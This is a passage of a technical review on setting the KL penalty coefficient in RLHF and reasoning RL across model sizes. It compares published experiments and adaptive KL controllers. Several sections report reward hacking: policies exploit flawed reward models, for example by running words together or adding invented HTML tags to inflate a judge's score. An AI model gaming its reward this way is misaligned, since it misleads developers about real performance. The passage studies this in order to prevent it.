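With the chosen coefficients, the larger reward model raised GSM8K accuracy from 53% to 58%, but the overall average rose only from 62.2 to 62.8. Factors other than the reward model's size also mattered. A 13-billion-parameter model trained on a broader mix of preferences had the highest score of the four compared on RewardBench, a test of reward-model accuracy. It scored 79.8, against 73.6 for the 70-billion-parameter model above, yet its policy averaged only 61.6. Accuracy on a fixed test set is therefore a poor guide to how small β can safely be.

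The difference between 0.05 and 0.0325 may also come partly from the scale of the scores, since Ivison and colleagues did not normalise their rewards. If the larger model's scores were about 65% as spread out as the smaller model's, the two coefficients would be equally strong. They found PPO quite robust to differences in score range, so scale is less likely to be the whole explanation. Comparing the policies at equal realised KL would settle the question.

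### When the policy and the reward model grow together

Many developers train the reward model from the same base model as the policy, so the two increase in size together. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) did this in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, an open reproduction of Stiennon and colleagues' summarisation experiments. They trained Pythia policies of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, each with a reward model of the same size, and used four random seeds. Every run used a β of 0.05 and the same learning rate.

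GPT-3.5, as the judge, preferred summaries from the best policy at the largest size, 6.9 billion parameters, to human-written ones almost 80% of the time. But two of the 1-billion-parameter runs reached KLs of about 50 and 85 nats, and the judge preferred their summaries less than 20% of the time. These policies ran words together without spaces.

Both runs scored higher than the others on the quantity PPO was optimising, the reward after the KL penalty. At β = 0.05, a KL of 85 nats subtracts 4.25 points from the reward, about two and a half times the standard deviation of that reward model's scores. The reward model overrated the broken summaries by enough to outweigh this penalty.

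The policy's small size need not be the cause, because the reward models differed a great deal:

| Parameters of policy and reward model | Reward model's accuracy on human preferences | Its agreement with GPT-3.5 | Standard deviation of its scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 63% | about 40% | 1.66 |
| 2.8 billion | 67% | 73% | 1.36 |
| 6.9 billion | 69% | 77% | 1.91 |

The smallest reward model disagreed with the judge more often than it agreed, so even a large policy trained against it might have scored badly. The last column shows another problem with using one β at every size, as Huang and colleagues did. The spread of the scores changed with size, though not steadily, so the penalty's effective strength changed too. Relative to the spread, the penalty was about 40% stronger at 2.8 billion parameters than at 6.9 billion.

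*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) varied both β and model size, using methods that need no separate reward model. The best known of these methods, direct preference optimisation (DPO), uses the formula for the optimal policy to write the reward as β · ln(π/ρ) plus a constant for each prompt. DPO then trains the policy directly on pairs of responses, so that this implied reward predicts which response people preferred.

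Suppose the implied rewards of two responses have to differ by 2 points. The difference between their log-ratios must then reach 4 nats at β = 0.5 and 20 nats at β = 0.1, so a smaller β again allows the policy to move further from the reference model.

Rafailov and colleagues trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on about 92,000 pairs of summaries. They used seven values of β and three methods: DPO, IPO (which aims for a fixed gap between the two summaries) and SLiC (which stops widening the gap once it is large enough). They then used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with human-written ones.

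As KL increased, quality rose and then fell for all three methods. At the same β values, the smallest model reached a much higher KL than the larger ones and began to overoptimise almost immediately. The 6.9-billion-parameter model overoptimised less, and hardly at all with IPO. Even at that size, runs with a small β performed best after a quarter of the data.

The PPO formula from Gao and colleagues also fitted these results when GPT-4's preferences replaced the gold score. Its error was half that of a quadratic curve in KL, but a quadratic curve in √KL fitted about as well.

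These results show that the same β can lead to very different KL values at different model sizes, but they can't isolate the cause. A model trained with DPO is both the policy and the implied reward model, so changing its size changes both. The learning rate was also the same at every size, so differences in training speed could explain part of the gap. Finally, DPO learns from a fixed set of responses, so the policy doesn't get feedback on its current outputs as it would in PPO.

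The table compares what each experiment varied.

| Experiment | Policy size | Reward-model size | KL coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 1.2B and 6B | 3M to 3B, varied separately | 0, plus a sweep at 1.2B |
| Ouyang and colleagues | 1.3B, 6B and 175B | 6B | 0.02, plus a sweep at an unstated size |
| Ivison and colleagues | 13B | 13B and 70B | 0.01 to 0.05 |
| Huang and colleagues | 1B, 2.8B and 6.9B | Same as the policy | 0.05 |
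| Rafailov and colleagues | 1B, 2.8B and 6.9B | Part of the policy | Seven values |
| Aouad and colleagues | 4B, with no training | 0.6B, 1.7B and 4B | None in best-of-n; varied when reweighting |

Of the experiments that trained a policy, only those by Gao and colleagues varied each size separately and related true quality to KL.

### Whether a KL budget carries over better than a coefficient

The curves from Gao and colleagues suggest that errors in β cost more than errors in a KL budget. They found that the proxy score eventually grows roughly in proportion to d, the square root of the KL. Call the slope c. A run that maximises c · d − β · d² settles at d = c/(2β), so

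KL = c² / (4β²)

Halving β therefore quadruples the KL. From the best setting, halving β would reduce the gain in gold score to 61% of its maximum, while doubling the KL budget would reduce it to 92%. This calculation is only a rough guide because it assumes that the run lasts long enough to settle and that c doesn't depend on β.

InstructGPT's ratings are at least compatible with it. Lowering β from 0.02 to 0.01 would quadruple the KL, yet both values were rated about equally well. This fits the curve if the peak lies between the two resulting KLs, since half the best KL gives 95% of the maximum gain and twice the best KL gives 92%. The runs may also have ended before β had much effect.

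The slope c rises in proportion to the scale of the reward model's scores. If one reward model's scores are 40% more spread out than another's, as with two that Huang and colleagues trained, the same β leads to about twice the KL. A KL budget avoids this problem because it isn't measured in units of reward.

The evidence favours copying the KL budget, rather than β, to a larger policy trained with the same reward model. The two policies that Gao and colleagues compared peaked at almost the same KL, while the models that Rafailov and colleagues trained with the same β ended at very different KLs. However, the two teams used different algorithms, and neither copied both settings to a larger policy and compared the results.

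Gao and colleagues found that the best KL rises with a larger reward model, and Ivison and colleagues found that the best β falls. If Ivison and colleagues' two reward models had scores on the same scale, their change in β from 0.05 to 0.0325 would allow about 2.4 times the KL. A developer who copies either setting from a small reward model to a larger one will probably restrain the policy more than necessary, which loses some quality but is less harmful than restraining it too little.

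A KL budget does not carry over between algorithms either. PPO used far more KL than best-of-n sampling to reach the same gold score, so a budget in nats taken from the experiments by Aouad and colleagues would be much too small for PPO.

One later result is evidence against copying a KL budget even between policies. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) tested training that rewards varied output instead of closeness to a reference model, again on Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. At 1 billion and 6.9 billion, the KL grew steadily without an immediate collapse. At 2.8 billion, similar KL values came with severe overoptimisation, so the safe KL did not consistently rise or fall with model size. This result may not apply to ordinary RLHF, since training with a KL penalty remained stable at a learning rate ten times as high.

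## Experiments with small and zero penalties in reasoning training

When the reward is an automatic check, a KL penalty has less reward error to guard against, so the main reasons to use one are to steady training or to preserve varied outputs and earlier abilities. For accuracy on the trained task, most experiments favour β = 0 when the check is reliable. The evidence on stability and forgetting is more mixed, and most direct comparisons used models with 7 billion parameters or fewer.

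### Removing the penalty

After DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, many teams tried to reproduce it. At least two compared training with and without a KL penalty, and *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) summarises both comparisons.

Open-Reasoner-Zero used PPO on base models, which have had no fine-tuning on example responses. Its largest run started from Qwen2.5-32B-Base. A comparison of training with and without the KL penalty suggested that training at this scale doesn't need the penalty, which held back the growth in response length. Longer responses often accompany better reasoning, because the model starts to check and revise its work. A penalty that keeps the model close to one that answers briefly may therefore hinder the change that training is meant to produce.

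The Skywork-OR1 team started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model already fine-tuned on R1's long responses. When they trained it with a KL penalty, the KL divergence from the reference model fell quickly towards zero, and accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for school students, levelled off. The KL can only fall if the policy has already moved away from the reference model, so the penalty was undoing earlier changes as well as slowing new ones. The team removed the penalty, and their 7-billion-parameter mathematics model reached 69.8% on AIME 2024, up from 55.5% for the starting checkpoint, though removing the penalty was only one of many choices behind that gain.

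Zhang and colleagues don't give either team's coefficient, so we can't rule out that a smaller penalty would have done less harm. They also list two projects, Light-R1 and Logic-RL, that kept the penalty and still reported substantial improvements.

### Three coefficients on a 7-billion-parameter model

In *AGPO*, Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model already specialised in mathematics, on 7,500 competition problems with the KL coefficient β at 0, 0.0005 and 0.001. Their algorithm, also called AGPO, changes GRPO's advantages so that wrong answers count for more than right ones. If half of a group's answers are right, GRPO gives right answers an advantage of +1 and wrong answers −1, while AGPO gives them about +0.45 and −1.45.

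Accuracy with a single answer per question (pass@1) was highest at β = 0 and fell with each increase in β on all five test sets. On the MATH test set it fell from 77.2% to 76.8% and then 76.3%, and the average over the five sets fell from 43.7% to 43.0% and then 42.5%. The five sets all test the same three trained models, so they are not five independent confirmations. The results also include no measure of how much repeated runs would vary.

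The penalty didn't preserve variety either. Pass@256 is the chance that at least one of 256 answers is right, and it drops when a policy narrows to a few approaches. Pass@256 was never higher with a penalty than without one, and the difference was less than a point on every test set.

These differences are small, but they affect the comparison between algorithms. In the main experiments, AGPO ran at β = 0 and GRPO at β = 0.005. The table shows pass@1 for both, along with AGPO's results at β = 0.001.

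| Test set | AGPO, β = 0 | AGPO, β = 0.001 | GRPO, β = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 77.2% | 76.3% | 76.2% |
| Olympiad | 38.6% | 37.4% | 37.5% |
| AIME 2024 | 30.1% | 28.5% | 28.4% |

At β = 0.001, AGPO's lead in pass@1 disappears, so the lead may come from the lower coefficient rather than the new advantages. A GRPO run at β = 0 would settle this. AGPO still leads in pass@256 at β = 0.001, with 96.3% against 94.7% on MATH.

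Xu and colleagues argue that AGPO needs the penalty less than PPO or GRPO do. Training on a right answer takes probability from every alternative, including other right answers. Training against a wrong answer spreads its probability over alternatives that were already likely, which preserves more of the original distribution. If this is correct, their result at β = 0 may not hold for ordinary GRPO. They also used β = 0 for Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but ran the sweep only on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model.

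### Rewards that are easier to game

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* compares GRPO training with and without a KL penalty, using Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on GSM8K with two kinds of reward. One reward checked the final answer by rule. The other came from a judge, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which saw the correct answer and scored each response from 1 to 5. A third set of runs used gradient regularisation, which has no reference model and penalises large gradients to steer training away from policies whose reward would change sharply after a small change in their weights.

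| Correctness reward | Policy size | Accuracy before training | β = 0 | β = 0.05 | Gradient regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | 0.5B | 3.0% | 52.1 ± 0.3% | 44.2 ± 1.2% | 56.2 ± 1.0% |
| Rule | 1.5B | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| Judge | 0.5B | 3.0% | 20.7 ± 3.8% | 24.2 ± 1.7% | 41.0 ± 2.8% |
| Judge | 1.5B | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

The figures for 0.5 billion parameters are averages over three seeds, with standard deviations. Those for 1.5 billion have no measure of spread.

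At 1.5 billion parameters, the best choice of β depended on the reward. With the rule-based reward, the penalty lowered accuracy by half a point. With the judge's score as the reward, the policy trained at β = 0 ended far below its starting accuracy, while the penalised one reached 55.5%. Policies trained without a penalty learned to raise the judge's score by adding unnecessary brackets and invented HTML tags. The penalty prevented the worst of this, but the penalised policy's final accuracy was still 17 points lower than that of the policy trained with the rule-based reward and the same β.

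At 0.5 billion parameters, the judge led to poor results with or without the penalty, and the difference was within the variation across seeds. A larger policy may be better at finding the judge's weaknesses, which would make the penalty more valuable as policies grow, but the only evidence for this is one collapse at one size.

The same researchers also tested learned reward models on general instructions, searching for the best β at each model size. In these tests, the penalty raised the share of responses that another model preferred to a reference response at all three sizes: from 12.8% to 16.9% at 0.5 billion parameters, from 21.7% to 27.6% at 1.5 billion and from 44.2% to 52.8% at 3 billion.

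With the rule-based reward, the penalty lowered the smaller model's accuracy by eight points and the larger one's by almost nothing. One explanation is that the smaller model had to change more. Raising accuracy from 3.0% to 52.1% requires a KL divergence of at least 1.1 nats per response, while going from 37.5% to 72.9% requires only about 0.26. Still, at β = 0.05 the penalty on 1.1 nats is only about 0.06 points of reward, compared with 2 points for a correct answer. At the optimum, a penalty this weak would allow almost perfect accuracy even from a 3% start. It probably slowed the smaller model's training rather than limiting the accuracy it could reach, in which case a longer run would narrow the eight-point gap.

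The starting score of 3% probably reflects trouble with the required answer format more than weak arithmetic, since Mroueh measured 21% for the same 0.5-billion-parameter model on the same test set. The model's size may therefore not be the reason for the low score. A different prompt might have removed much of the penalty's harmful effect on a model of the same size.

This test also somewhat favoured the runs without regularisation. The researchers tried two learning rates for those runs, but they took β = 0.05 from their experiments with learned reward models and did not tune it for mathematics. Since 0.05 is at least fifty times the values that Xu and colleagues tried, the result provides little evidence about very small penalties.

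Gradient regularisation beat both options in all four rows. Training against the judge clearly needed some restraint, but it didn't have to be a penalty for moving away from the original model.

### Stability in longer runs

A run with β = 0 can look best at first but deteriorate later. Xu and colleagues saw a noticeable decline after hundreds of gradient steps without a penalty, though they still recommend β = 0. The choice of β therefore depends partly on how long training runs.

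Overall accuracy can hide a decline on the hardest questions. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on MATH without any regularisation improved from 46.3% to 54.8% overall. On the hardest fifth of the questions, accuracy rose from 11.7% to 15.2% in the first 250 steps, then fell to 14.3% by step 1,000. On the easiest fifth, it kept rising over the same period, from 87.0% to 87.9%. With gradient regularisation, accuracy on the hardest questions continued to improve, reaching 16.2%. The experiment did not include a run with a KL penalty, so it does not show whether a small β would prevent the decline.

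The TMax team, which trained agents to use a terminal, dropped a small KL penalty even though it had made collapses less severe. A penalty that lowers reward and only makes collapses less severe is not worth using if other changes can prevent them.

The strongest result in favour of a penalty comes from a toy model. In *Target Policy Optimization*, Kaddour (2026) trained a two-layer transformer to reverse short sequences of binary symbols, rewarding it only when the whole answer was correct. For sequences of seven symbols, GRPO's final error rate was 14.5% with a KL penalty and 66.6% without one. For eight symbols, the rates were 27.6% and 92.5%. Each figure is an average over 20 seeds, so the differences are unlikely to be due to chance.

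However, this penalty pulled the policy towards the version that had generated the current batch, not towards a fixed reference model, so it limited the size of each update, much as clipping does. The toy model also had no earlier abilities to protect. The experiment shows that GRPO can need extra restraint between updates when success is rare, but it isn't evidence for anchoring a language model to its starting point.

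Kaddour also tested training that ignores groups in which every response earns the same reward. When GRPO takes several gradient steps on a batch, the penalty on these groups pulls the policy back after other groups have moved it. Ignoring them raised the error rate from 6.3% to 29.7%.

The Skywork-OR1 and DAPO teams drop these groups for the opposite reason. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, was used to train a 32-billion-parameter model without a KL penalty. According to Zhang and colleagues, both teams hold that the groups add nothing to the main objective but can still contribute to a KL or entropy term, which makes training less stable. The two findings are compatible, because a pull towards the last batch's policy limits sudden changes, while a pull towards a distant reference model reverses what the policy has learned. The number of such groups also changes with model size, because a stronger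 model gets every response right on more questions. A penalty towards the reference model therefore acts alone more often in stronger models.

### Forgetting earlier abilities

Forgetting closely tracked KL drift in the experiments by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, so a KL penalty should help preserve earlier abilities. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests this by training Qwen3 models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters first on mathematics and then on general chat, and measuring how much mathematical ability survived. The chat reward came from a learned reward model, so only the mathematics stage used an automatic check.

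The reference model was the policy after the mathematics stage. During chat training, the penalty applied only to a set of 512 mathematics prompts, so it did not directly constrain the chat responses. Usually, the penalty applies to the same responses that receive the reward.

The researchers compared the usual reverse KL with forward KL, which swaps the direction and in practice trains the policy to keep producing the reference model's own answers. They searched for the best β only at 1.7 billion parameters and found 0.001 for reverse KL and 1 for forward KL. This thousandfold difference shows that a coefficient is hard to interpret without knowing the form of the penalty. For reverse KL, 0.001 was the smallest value they tried, so a smaller one might have worked better.

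They then reused both values at the other two sizes. The table shows average accuracy on three mathematics tests and the reward model's score for chat.

| Model and measure | Before chat training | No penalty | Reverse KL, β = 0.001 | Forward KL, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B, mathematics | 45.9% | 4.1% | 34.4% | 35.8% |
| 0.6B, chat | −12.9 | 74.0 | 61.1 | 67.6 |
| 1.7B, mathematics | 58.6% | 35.0% | 41.2% | 52.1% |
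| 1.7B, chat | −8.9 | 37.5 | 38.3 | 36.6 |
| 4B, mathematics | 69.8% | 56.0% | 23.6% | 62.3% |
| 4B, chat | −5.1 | 49.1 | 37.3 | 50.0 |

At every model size, forward KL at β = 1 preserved more mathematical ability than training without a penalty, and it clearly reduced chat performance only in the smallest model.

A reverse KL penalty with β = 0.001 helped at 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, but at 4 billion the penalised model was far worse at mathematics than the unpenalised one, and worse at chat too. An overly strong penalty would have kept mathematics close to 69.8% at the expense of chat, so poor results on both look more like unstable training. The software's penalty estimator could be responsible, since some estimators add noise without constraining the policy. Measuring the realised KL and repeating the runs would help test this.

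Without a penalty, the smallest model lost 91% of its mathematical accuracy, the middle one lost 40% and the largest lost 20%. This suggests that larger models forget less and need the penalty less. The smallest model is weak evidence for this, because it trained on chat for 800 steps instead of 600 and gained much more reward, so it probably moved further from its starting point. Comparing the other two is fairer because both trained for 600 steps. Of these, the 4-billion-parameter model gained more chat reward and forgot less.

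The researchers' own method, CoKL, compares the policy and the reference model only on correct answers. It therefore penalizes changes in how probability is divided among correct answers, but not shifts of probability from wrong answers to correct ones. In theory, this removes the limit that an ordinary KL penalty puts on accuracy. With β = 1 at every size, the 0.6-billion-parameter model kept 36.4% in mathematics and scored 74.4 in chat, as high as without a penalty. At 4 billion parameters, CoKL's results barely differed from those of forward KL.

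This kind of protection takes extra compute, because the policy has to generate answers to old questions as well as new ones. For a model with 0.6 billion parameters, the first training step took 323 seconds with CoKL and 205 seconds without a penalty. Developers also have to know in advance which abilities they want to keep.

### What the choice depends on

Whether the KL penalty helps seems to depend mostly on how easily the policy can game the reward. The GSM8K runs at 1.5 billion parameters are the best evidence, because only the source of the correctness score changed while the model, the questions and β stayed the same. The effect of the penalty went from a loss of half a point to a gain of 54 points. Even without repeated runs, a difference that large is hard to attribute to chance. A reward described as "verifiable" can still be gamed, since the policy gamed the score from a judge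 that had been given the correct answer.

The starting checkpoint has a weaker influence. Open-Reasoner-Zero started from base models, Skywork-OR1 from a distilled reasoning model and AGPO from a model specialised in mathematics, and all three did at least as well without the penalty. The checkpoint probably affects how much a penalty hurts performance, since restricting change does more harm to a model that has to change more.

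The effect of model size remains largely untested. The GSM8K experiments cover a threefold range of model sizes with one untuned coefficient, and the retention experiments cover a sevenfold range with coefficients tuned at a single size. None of these studies reports a sweep of several coefficients, including zero, at more than one size with a reliable automatic check, so they cannot show whether the best small β rises or falls as models grow.

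A setting of β = 0 is easier to copy from one setup to another because it doesn't need rescaling when the reward scale, estimator or response length changes. But without the penalty, the learning rate and the number of steps have to limit how far the policy moves. A short run on a small model may also end before the late decline that Xu and colleagues saw.

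## Controllers that adjust the coefficient during training

With a fixed β, runs that differ only in their random seeds can end at quite different KL values. To make such runs comparable, Ziegler and colleagues used a controller with a target KL in some experiments.

In one of these experiments, they trained some policies directly on a known sentiment score and others on reward models that had learned that score from varying amounts of data. They ran five seeds of each with the same KL target of 8 nats, so differences in the final score mostly reflected reward model quality.

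### From doubling and halving to small steps

Controllers are older than RLHF. Lambert recounts that an early variant of PPO doubled β when the KL was above a target and halved it when the KL was below. Four doublings raise β sixteenfold, so this rule quickly corrects a bad starting value.

Such large steps suited that penalty because it measured the distance from the previous policy, which starts from zero at every update, so a change in β takes full effect by the next measurement. The distance from a fixed reference model builds up over many updates and takes many more to shrink, so a rule that kept doubling β in the meantime would overshoot badly.

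Ziegler and colleagues therefore needed a gentler rule. After each batch, their controller calculates how far the KL is from the target, as a fraction of the target. It limits this error to the range from −0.2 to 0.2, then multiplies β by a number close to 1:

e = clip( (KL − target) / target, −0.2, 0.2 )

new β = β · (1 + 0.1 · e)

The factor of 0.1 is the gain, which sets how strongly the controller reacts. The table shows the rule applied with a target of 8 nats.

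| Measured KL (nats) | Relative error | Error after clipping | Change in β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −100% | −0.2 | −2% |
| 4 | −50% | −0.2 | −2% |
| 7.2 | −10% | −0.1 | −1% |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | None |
| 8.8 | +10% | +0.1 | +1% |
| 16 | +100% | +0.2 | +2% |

Because the rule multiplies β, a given error changes β by the same proportion whether β is 0.001 or 1. The controller can also compensate for differences in reward scale, since β keeps changing until the KL equals the target. If a new reward model's scores are twice as spread out, β should eventually settle at about twice its old value. With a fixed coefficient, the developer would have to notice the difference and rescale β by hand.

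### How long a correction takes

β can change by at most 2% per update, so a tenfold increase takes 117 updates and a tenfold decrease takes 114. Ziegler and colleagues trained on 2 million responses, in batches of 1,024 for the style tasks and 512 for summarisation. That gives about 1,950 and 3,900 batches, so a tenfold change would take about 6% of a style run and 3% of a summarisation run. Many reasoning runs last only a few hundred updates. In a run of 600, the same change would take almost a fifth of the training.

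Most corrections are smaller than tenfold. If the KL settles in proportion to 1/β², as the curves from Gao and colleagues suggest, bringing it down from twice the target requires raising β by only 41%. At the maximum rate, β rises that much in 18 updates. The full correction takes longer because β changes more slowly once the KL is within 20% of the target, and the policy needs time to respond.

The controller works less well at the start of a run. The policy begins as a copy of the reference model, so the KL is zero and β falls by 2% at every update until the KL passes 80% of the target. If that takes 100 updates, β will have dropped to 13% of its starting value. The KL is then likely to overshoot the target, and β needs about another 100 updates to recover. This hardly matters in a run of several thousand updates, but it could affect most of a short one.

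Model size affects this early drop. Gao and colleagues compared two policies, and the larger one moved away from its reference model more slowly, so under this controller its β would have had more time to fall. Two models of different sizes with the same starting β and target could therefore have very different penalties as they approach the target.

### The horizon setting in software libraries

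Libraries usually replace the gain with a setting called the horizon. OpenDILab's *Source code for lightrft.trainer.kl_controller*, part of a library for reinforcement learning on language models, has this version of the rule:

new β = β · (1 + e · n / horizon)

Here e is the same clipped error, and n is a number that the training program supplies at each update. The gain is now n/horizon, so it depends on what the program counts. OpenDILab describes n as the number of training steps taken. If a program supplies 1 at every update, a horizon of 10 reproduces the original gain of 0.1. If it supplies the number of responses in the batch, a batch of 1,024 needs a horizon of about 10,000 to give the same gain.

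The table shows how the speed varies when the horizon stays at 10,000.

| n at each update | Largest increase in β per update | Updates for a tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.002% | about 115,000 |
| 64 | 0.13% | about 1,800 |
| 512 | 1.0% | about 226 |
| 1,024 | 2.0% | about 114 |
| 4,096 | 8.2% | about 29 |

In the first row, the program counts updates, but the horizon is scaled for a count of responses, so the "adaptive" β would barely move during any realistic run.

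If n counts responses, a tenfold change in β always takes roughly 115,000 to 120,000 responses. But the policy changes once per update, regardless of batch size. Larger batches therefore make β change faster relative to the policy, which can cause overshooting, while smaller ones can make the controller too slow to have much effect. Developers often change the batch size along with the model size, so a horizon copied from another run needs checking. Scaling the horizon in proportion to the batch size keeps the maximum change in β per update the same.

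PyTorch's *AdaptiveKLController* also uses a horizon. Each update takes a list of KL values, with no separate step count. Both libraries require the user to set the starting coefficient, the target and the horizon.

### PID control

The rule from Ziegler and colleagues reacts only to the current error. Engineers often use a PID controller, which combines the current error (proportional), the sum of past errors (integral) and the change in error since the last measurement (derivative). The integral term strengthens the correction when an error persists. The derivative term weakens it when the error is already shrinking, which reduces overshoot. Lambert writes that Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) brought full PID control to penalty coefficients in constrained reinforcement learning, where training must raise the reward while respecting a limit.

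Zhou (2026), in *Pixelis*, applied the idea to an 8-billion-parameter model that answers questions about images and videos with tools for zooming, tracking objects and reading text. The target is 0.15 nats per token, inside a permitted range (a "corridor") of 0.10 to 0.20. With e as the difference between the KL and the target, the rule is

new β = β · (1 + 0.30 · e + 0.05 · (sum of past errors) + 0.10 · (change in e))

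If the KL has stayed at 0.20 for ten updates, the proportional term adds 1.5% to β at the next update, the integral term adds 2.5%, and the derivative term adds nothing because the error is constant. The integral term keeps growing if the KL stays there. Zhou caps the sum of past errors at 5, keeps β between 0.001 and 100, smooths the measured KL, and switches off the derivative term for the first 100 steps.

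When switching to another base model, Zhou divides the error by the target so that the gains do not depend on the size of the target. At a target of 0.15, this makes every error 6.7 times larger, so the controller reacts 6.7 times as strongly with the same gains. Anyone copying the gains needs to know whether they are meant for the divided or the undivided error.

Even with this adjustment, Zhou advises retuning the gains at scales other than 8 billion parameters, first the proportional gain, then the derivative and finally the integral. This is sensible because the right gains depend on how quickly the policy responds to a change in β, which varies with the learning rate, batch size and model. But all the Pixelis experiments use the same 8-billion-parameter model, so they do not show how much the gains would have to change.

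The controller worked well in a final stage of training, in which the model learned from unlabelled questions by treating its own most common answer as correct. In this stage, the reference model was a running average of recent versions of the policy. Over 8,000 updates, the median KL was about 0.16 and the 95th percentile about 0.19, while accuracy rose from 73.0% to 76.5%. Without KL control, the KL passed 0.40 and accuracy collapsed. These results are good evidence that this kind of training needs some form of KL control, but a suitable fixed β might have worked too.

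The controller could not always keep the KL in its target range. With a cruder voting method, which counted every answer equally and never abstained, the 95th percentile of the KL rose to 0.29 and accuracy improved by 1.8 points instead of 3.5. Zhou describes the comparisons as using the same range, so the quality of the training signal also affected how well the controller could hold the KL.

### Controllers that follow accuracy

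A controller doesn't have to follow the KL. Lin, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *EXPO*, set β according to the share of correct responses in the current batch. They argue that a model failing most questions should be free to leave a weak reference model, while a model that succeeds has more to lose by drifting. If a is the batch accuracy, then

effective β = β · (tanh(a) + 1) / 2

The multiplier is 0.50 when every response is wrong, 0.73 when half are right and 0.88 when all are right. With a base β of 0.02, the effective coefficient stays between 0.010 and 0.018. Unlike a schedule fixed in advance, whether by hand or by automated search, this rule responds to the share of correct responses during training. But it does not use the realised KL, so it cannot correct a run that has drifted too far from the reference model.

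The increase in β is also small compared with the effect of GRPO's reward rescaling. As success on a question rises from 50% to 99%, the rescaling makes the penalty five times weaker relative to the reward. Under the new rule, the same rise in batch accuracy increases β by only 20%.

Lin and colleagues tested the rule on its own with Qwen3-8B-Base. Average pass@32 (at least one right answer in 32) on six mathematics tests rose from 74.0% with ordinary GRPO to 75.2%. All of the gain came from AIME 2025, where the score rose from 63.3% to 73.3%, or three more questions out of 30. Two of the other five scores stayed the same and three fell by 0.7 to 1.3 points. EXPO also trains more often on questions of medium difficulty. That change alone raised the average to 76.3%, and adding the accuracy rule brought it to 76.7%.

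Even if the small gain is real, it may come from a weaker penalty rather than from adapting β. The multiplier is always below 1, so the penalty was always weaker than in the comparison run, which used a fixed β of 0.02. Lin and colleagues note that a constant multiplier is the same as ordinary GRPO with a different β. A run with β fixed at about 0.015 would have separated the effect of adjusting β from the effect of lowering its average.

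They also used the same base coefficient and multiplier on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and the full method improved average scores at both sizes. They tested the two changes separately only at 8 billion parameters, so the result at 1.5 billion is weak evidence about the effect of the accuracy rule alone.

### Controllers that follow the training signal

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (Feng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives a stronger argument for adjusting the coefficient. Its method, Direct-OPD, uses the results of reinforcement learning on a small teacher model to train another, often larger, student model. The student's reward is the log-ratio of the teacher's token probabilities after and before reinforcement learning, which is positive for tokens that training made more likely. A KL penalty with coefficient α keeps the student near its own starting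 point.

The formula for the optimal policy shows why α is hard to set. If the teacher reached its optimum, its log-ratio for a response equals the reward divided by the teacher's β, plus a constant for each prompt. A teacher trained at β = 0.05 would therefore produce a signal twice as strong as one trained at β = 0.1 on the same reward, and the student would need twice the α to reach the same policy. The teacher's β and the scale of its reward cannot be determined from its two checkpoints, so Feng and colleagues conclude that no single α can be calibrated in advance for every teacher-student pair.

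The controller averages the signal over the tokens the student is likely to choose. If the average is positive, it raises α by 1% to avoid amplifying the signal too much. If the average is negative, it lowers α by 1% so that the student can move away from tokens the teacher learned to avoid. The controller keeps α between 0.5 and 2.5 and can cross that range in about 160 updates.

This rule only partly solves the problem. It uses only the sign of the signal, so a teacher whose signal is ten times as strong still changes α by 1% per update. If the average stays positive, α climbs to its upper limit of 2.5 and stays there, so its value is determined by the limit the developers chose.

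With a 1.5-billion-parameter teacher, the full method raised its students' accuracy on AIME 2024 from 48.3% to 58.3% for Qwen3-1.7B, from 72.5% to 77.6% for Qwen3-4B and from 56.7% to 63.1% for a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. These gains reflect the combined effect of the reward and the controller.

### Comparisons with a fixed coefficient

If true quality depends only on the KL the policy reaches, as it did in the PPO runs by Gao and colleagues, a controller should do no better than a fixed β that ends at the same KL. The controller's advantage is that it lets the developer find the right KL in fewer attempts.

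In *FSPO*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) directly compare a learned controller with simpler methods. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to repair structured data, with an automatic check as the reward and three seeds for each method. Their controller, also called FSPO, learns to adjust six settings together: the KL coefficient, the sampling temperature, the group size, the clipping range, the number of checks per response and the amount of extra optimisation. The simpler methods include a fixed combination of all six settings and a controller that adjusts only the KL coefficient.

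| Method | Accuracy on held-out tasks | Accuracy on a different test set | Failed intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best fixed combination | 60.1% | 52.4% | 6.1% |
| KL coefficient adjusted towards a target KL | 61.9% | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| Learned control of the KL coefficient only | 62.9% | 55.2% | 3.1% |
| Learned control of the number of checks only | 63.2% | 55.7% | 2.9% |
| Learned control of all six settings (FSPO) | 66.1% | 59.4% | 1.4% |

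For the failure rates in the last column, Hu and colleagues divided training into short intervals and counted an interval as failed if the KL exceeded 0.30, the loss or gradient stopped being finite, memory nearly ran out or the checking program timed out. A controller with a target KL of 0.10 will naturally avoid the first kind of failure, so its lower failure rate partly reflects control of the KL rather than better training.

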